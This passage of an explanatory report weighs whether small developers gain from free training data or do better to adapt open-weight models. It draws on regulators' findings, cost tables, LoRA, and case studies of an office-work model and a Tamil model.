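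The Common Pile excludes text written by language models because no court has decided whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. However, its video transcripts come from Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model trained on audio from the web. Common Corpus corrects scanned pages with a Llama 3-based model that sometimes rewrites badly damaged passages. Both collections therefore depend partly on models trained on unlicensed work, though this is a smaller compromise than training on a chatbot's essays, because transcripts and corrected pages stay close to their sources.

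Building an assistant is harder still, because Comma is only a base model. Training it on Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data, would bring in millions of answers from models whose own training data is mostly secret. The Common Pile contains some openly licensed exercises and conversations written by people, including those from the volunteer project OpenAssistant. A team could start with these, but they total only about three gigabytes and include little of the long reasoning or tool use that newer assistants learn from other models.

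## Does free data help small developers compete, or should they start from an existing model?

Free data lets small developers enter the field, but it doesn't help them catch up with the leaders, who can download the same pages. An organisation that mainly wants a working model will usually do better to adapt an existing one. There are other reasons to train from scratch, such as research or independence, but customers seldom pay for those.

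### What free data changes

Suppose there were no public crawl, and collecting and cleaning enough web text to train a language model cost $2 million. A start-up with $1 million could not train one, while a company with $1 billion would spend 0.2% of its budget on text. If the text were free, the start-up could train a model and spend its whole budget on computing. The larger company would also save $2 million, and it would still have a thousand times as much to spend.

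Economists call an obstacle like that $2 million a barrier to entry. Removing it can increase the number of competitors but gives none of them an advantage over the others. That advantage has to come from something rivals cannot easily get, such as computing power, skilled people, private data or many users.

Users matter partly because they share the cost of training. If training costs F, running the model costs c per answer and customers ask for Q answers, the average cost of an answer is

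F / Q + c

A $1 million training bill adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer if the model gives 10 million answers, and a tenth of a cent if it gives a billion. A small developer with few customers therefore has higher costs per answer than a large one with an equally good model, even if their training text was free.

### What economists and regulators found

In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that these costs push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. They expected one or a few companies to lead and many to compete hard on less advanced models, for which the necessary chips and know-how are easier to get. For the most advanced models, they disagreed with a senior Google engineer's claim, in a leaked memo, that neither Google nor OpenAI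 had any lasting protection against open-source rivals.

The market in 2026 has the two tiers they predicted, but no monopoly. In a September ranking that Mozilla reproduces, the top four models were closed and the next four were open-weight. Several companies compete for the lead, and the best open-weight models are a few months behind. One reason there is no monopoly may be that investors have been willing to fund several very expensive training programmes at once.

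Vipra and Korinek expected large technology companies to benefit from the emails, searches and videos they already held. They also cited a forecast that developers would run out of professionally edited text by 2024. Progress continued after that date, partly because developers now use models to write more text. Vipra and Korinek noted that generating data takes computing, so a shortage of text makes computing a bigger barrier. This is consistent with later projects such as K2-Horizon, which relied heavily on generated text.

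Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began studying the same market in May 2023. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) found that public text made up most pretraining data and left open whether developers would need private data in future. Some firms told the CMA that search companies had an advantage because websites that want to appear in search results rarely block their crawlers. One firm estimated that making crawled text as useful as a search company's index would cost tens of millions of dollars.

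As feared, news publishers now block Common Crawl's crawler far more often than Microsoft's search crawler. The cost of cleaning the data is now a much smaller barrier, because Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and others give away cleaned corpora.

By April 2024 the CMA had become more worried, and its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said "we have real concerns". The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) distinguished four kinds of training data by how easily competitors can get them:

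| Kind of data | Who can get it | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Anyone | More websites refuse crawlers, but old snapshots remain available |
| Synthetic data | Anyone with a good model and enough computing | Both large and small developers use it heavily |
| Private data for sale | Those who can pay | Newspaper deals cost more than a small organisation's whole budget |
| A company's own private data | Only that company | Chatbot conversations have become a major source |

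The regulator warned that limits on web scraping would help companies that own private data or can afford to buy it. Companies that had already trained on scraped text might also keep an advantage over later entrants. So far, old snapshots have reduced that advantage for general knowledge, but they don't contain recent news. A court ruling against training on them would hurt newcomers much more.

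The report also cites a claim by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the company's stock of publicly shared pictures and videos is larger than Common Crawl. The comparison matters little for text models but is relevant to models trained on images, which Common Crawl mostly lacks.

Regulators also considered whether companies with many users would improve their models faster by learning from user feedback. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, objected that this was a question of access to data, not of who entered the market first. The evidence the CMA collected was mixed. One firm said that it could not retrain its model on user feedback, and that doing so would be very expensive anyway.

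The CMA was consistently concerned about access to computing power. Buyers of H100 chips faced waits of up to a year in late 2023, and chips were scarce again in early 2026. One firm told the CMA that top engineers choose employers partly for their computing resources, so a start-up short of computing power may also find it harder to hire.

Later official work has focused on computing and partnerships between companies. In June 2024, France's competition authority suggested opening public supercomputers to private AI developers. The following month, the CMA and its US and EU counterparts jointly warned that a few companies might control the chips, data and expertise that others need. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission raised similar concerns about cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The CMA reviewed several such deals but opened no in-depth investigations.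 Smaller developers have seen more visible results from public supercomputers, including the Swiss model Apertus and the European Prelude 9B.

### What it costs to adapt a model

Adapting an open-weight model avoids most of the fixed cost of training. The table compares ways to get a model with eight billion parameters, using the 6ND rule and $2 per GPU-hour:

| Approach | Tokens | Computing cost |
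|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch at 20 tokens per parameter | 160 billion | $10,700 |
| Train from scratch on as much text as Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | $2.4 million |
| Download Qwen 3 8B and train it further on one language or field | 10 billion | $670 |
| Download Qwen 3 8B and train it on example conversations | 100 million | $7 |

Even if an inexperienced team paid four times these prices, the third option would cost less than $3,000. Preparing the examples and testing the results would probably cost more than the computing.

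Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this possible on modest hardware. Ordinary training changes every parameter, and for a model of this size it needs about 128 gigabytes of memory, more than one H100 has. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. For example, to a square block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or 16.8 million in all, LoRA can add two thin blocks, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which are multiplied together to form a correction to the original. The thin blocks contain 131,072 parameters, less than 1% as many. Training then needs about 16 gigabytes for the model, plus some working space.

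The best open-weight models are still too large for most small organisations to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at two bytes each, it needs about 70 H100s just to hold it in memory. In practice a small team adapts a smaller model, which is further behind the leading models.

Running the adapted model can also be difficult. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named infrastructure costs as a problem with open models, and 23% named complex deployment. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. A model trained from scratch has the same running costs, so these problems are not a reason to prefer either route.

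### Adapting a model for office work

Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) reports gains from adapting an existing model. The company, which makes software for office work, started with GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks from finance, law, consulting and business operations. The adapted model scored higher than the original on all six tests the company chose, by an average of 4.1 points, and wrote 6.5% fewer tokens.

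Such work rarely has one right answer, so each task came with a list of criteria that a grader marked as met or unmet. Good criteria are difficult to write because requiring a particular phrase excludes good answers that use other words, while requiring only a "useful" memo lets poor ones pass. The company's criteria specify the facts and conditions an answer must include, but not the wording.

Paper Instruments considered using records of real users' work but found that users' requests omit too much detail. A user who asks about the "top 10" medical technology companies may mean the largest by revenue, but an equally good answer might rank them by market value. Tasks written by experts avoid this problem but are expensive, so the company generated all its tasks artificially. Its results suggest that a developer can work around some of the shortage of public office tasks, at least if it can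 design good ones.

On the company's own set of office tasks, the adapted model cost $0.13 per task and scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which cost $8.19. It scored within three points of Claude Opus 5.5, which cost $6.96. These costs exclude training. The comparison with closed models may favour the adapted model, because the company that trained it also designed the test. The average gain of 4.1 points is a better guide to what adaptation added. A small developer starting from scratch would first have had to build a model as good as GLM.

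### The Tamil team's comparison

Kumaresan and colleagues pretrained their own Tamil model for $4,765. They also used LoRA to adapt Google's Gemma 4 E4B to Tamil on 144,076 conversations. The adaptation needed only one DGX Spark, a desktop computer from NVIDIA.

They measured translation on a scale from 0 to 100 that compares sequences of letters with a human translation. They also had an AI judge decide how many of 50 replies to everyday messages were usable:

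| Measure | Own model | Adapted Gemma | Google's original Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Tamil | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.3 |
| Translation into English | 55.4 | 42.8 | 44.0 |
| Usable replies out of 50 | 25 | 34 | 23 |
| Tokens per Tamil word | 1.55 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Parameters (billions) | 2.5 | 8 | 8 |

The team's own model was clearly better at translation than the adapted Gemma, but part of its lead comes from the training data. Translation made up about a fifth of its post-training, while the adapted Gemma was trained on an earlier set of conversations with much less translation. That training made it worse at translation than Google's original Gemma. The original is a fairer comparison, and the team's model still beat it with less than a third as many parameters.

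Adapted Gemma was better at conversation. It did better than the team's final model on 14 prompts and worse on five, but that lead could be chance. The evidence for Gemma's lead is stronger in a comparison with an earlier version of the team's model that had learned from largely the same conversations. Gemma did better on 19 of those prompts and worse on seven. The team's model mostly failed on everyday facts. For example, it explained clouds when asked how shadows form, and it recommended a measuring tape for weighing vegetables.

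The most likely explanation is that Gemma was trained on far more text. Google does not disclose how much, but it trained the previous generation on 2 trillion to 14 trillion tokens, compared with 50 billion for the Tamil model. A team building a Tamil assistant would therefore do better to adapt Gemma and include plenty of translation in the training data. There is more reason to train a new model if the team mainly needs a small translator.

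The comparison also weakens one argument for starting from scratch. The Tamil team wanted its own tokenizer because Qwen 2.5 breaks Tamil words into so many tokens, but Gemma needs only about a quarter as many. Choosing a suitable model to adapt can therefore solve most of the problem. Developers can also extend an existing model's vocabulary, as Tamil-LLaMA did by adding 16,000 Tamil tokens to Llama 2's and then continuing its training.

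### Reasons to train from scratch

The broadest case for training from scratch is about understanding and control. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares an open-weight model to a finished program that comes without its source code. Recht argues that machine learning advanced because researchers shared their data, code and tests, and that secrecy now holds it back.

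He predicts that if a fully open model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 existed, outsiders would find ways to train it 1,000 times more efficiently within months. That seems optimistic, since the NanoGPT speedrun, also an open effort, took nearly two years to make training about 31 times faster. But even a tenfold gain would matter a great deal to organisations with small budgets.

Research is the clearest reason to want the full record. Ai2, the Allen Institute, says outsiders have used its open models to trace where reasoning abilities come from and to find gaps in medical knowledge. But many studies need only the parameters. Lambert, who helped build Olmo, lists seven open-weight models or families that researchers have used, along with seven fully open ones. One well-documented model can serve thousands of researchers, so most don't need to train their own and can start from Olmo 3 or one of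 its intermediate versions.

Fully open models are also easier to adapt without damaging their existing skills. Further training can weaken those skills, as Gemma's translation scores show. Developers can limit the damage by mixing in some of the original training text, but they have to guess what that text was if the model's owner keeps it secret.

Another reason to train a new model is that large companies have little incentive to serve neglected languages. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings under the control of the communities that supplied them. A community that wants that control may prefer to train its own model even if an adapted one would perform better.

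Some organisations want independence from foreign suppliers. Recht says that all the competitive open-weight models are Chinese, which makes many developers reluctant to trust them. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. There are now more alternatives, including Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and Amazon's Ergo, which was released in December but trails the best Chinese models.

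Training from scratch also lets a developer choose text with a clear legal status, but this takes deliberate effort. Kumaresan and colleagues trained their Tamil model partly on a translated dataset whose original licence forbids commercial use, and on text from two scanning tools whose terms restrict training. They asked both suppliers for permission but had not received it by late October. Gemma 4's licence is as permissive as their own, so training from scratch gave them a better record of their sources but no freer licence, and it left the legal questions unsettled.

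### Who would pay?

Few customers seem willing to pay for these benefits. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none disclosed its training data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Yet 79% of the developers in its survey used open models. Even Recht thinks an open-weight model is probably good enough for 99% of most people's work.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic offer to cover customers' legal costs if someone sues over a model's output, as the CMA noted in 2024. Many companies that worry about copyright may prefer this protection to a weaker model trained on openly licensed text, and a small developer could not afford to make a credible offer of the same kind.

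A public record of how a model was made helps many people who never pay for it, so private companies have too little reason to produce one. This is an argument for public or charitable funding, which already pays for most fully open models. Recht calls Marin and the Allen Institute "vastly under-resourced" and thinks they are the only groups committed to full openness, though the Institute of Foundation Models and the Swiss consortium have also published their data.

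He believes people and data are available and computing is the hard part, so he proposes pooling idle computers. But scattered machines with slow connections would waste much of their time exchanging results. Donated time on a few large clusters would be easier to use.

Funding for this work can be uncertain. In June 2026 there was a dispute over whether the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) would keep training models from scratch. On 30 November Ai2 said that its commitment to making research accessible "remains unchanged" and released the Olmicro models, all trained from scratch. This does not settle whether Ai2 will train a successor to the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which would cost far more than Olmicro's largest model.

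The institute uses both routes. For DR Tulu, a research assistant it released in 2025, it adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B.

### If open-weight releases stop

Lambert notes that a company may release open-weight models to make models cheap, because it earns its money from something people use with them, such as cloud computing or advertising. It may stop releasing them if its business changes. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026.

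A developer that has already downloaded a model can usually keep using it. The Apache licence on Gemma 4 and the Qwen models is irrevocable, but other licences give less protection. Lambert points out that Google reserved the right to remotely restrict use of earlier Gemma models. Companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, a limit few small organisations would reach. Courts have not tested many of these conditions.

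The greater harm from an end to open-weight releases would build up over time. If closed models kept improving for two years after the last release at the pace in Mozilla's data, they could handle software tasks about 20 times as long as at the start. An invoice-sorting system built on an old model would still work, but a company selling a coding assistant built on one would probably lose its customers.

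Fully open projects would then become much more important. At its current pace, Marin could match the last open-weight models of similar size in about a year. Small developers could then adapt Marin's models instead. Improving much beyond that level would be harder without newer open-weight models to learn from.

A government ban would be more disruptive than a voluntary stop, since it could also cover models already downloaded. The United States considered a ban in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. A ban on Chinese models would still leave developers with Gemma, Ergo and other alternatives. If it also covered models trained on Chinese models' outputs, it would affect Olmo 3, whose training data includes text from Qwen and DeepSeek. To be safe from such a rule, a developer would have to record every model that generated its training data, as well as every website the data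 came from.
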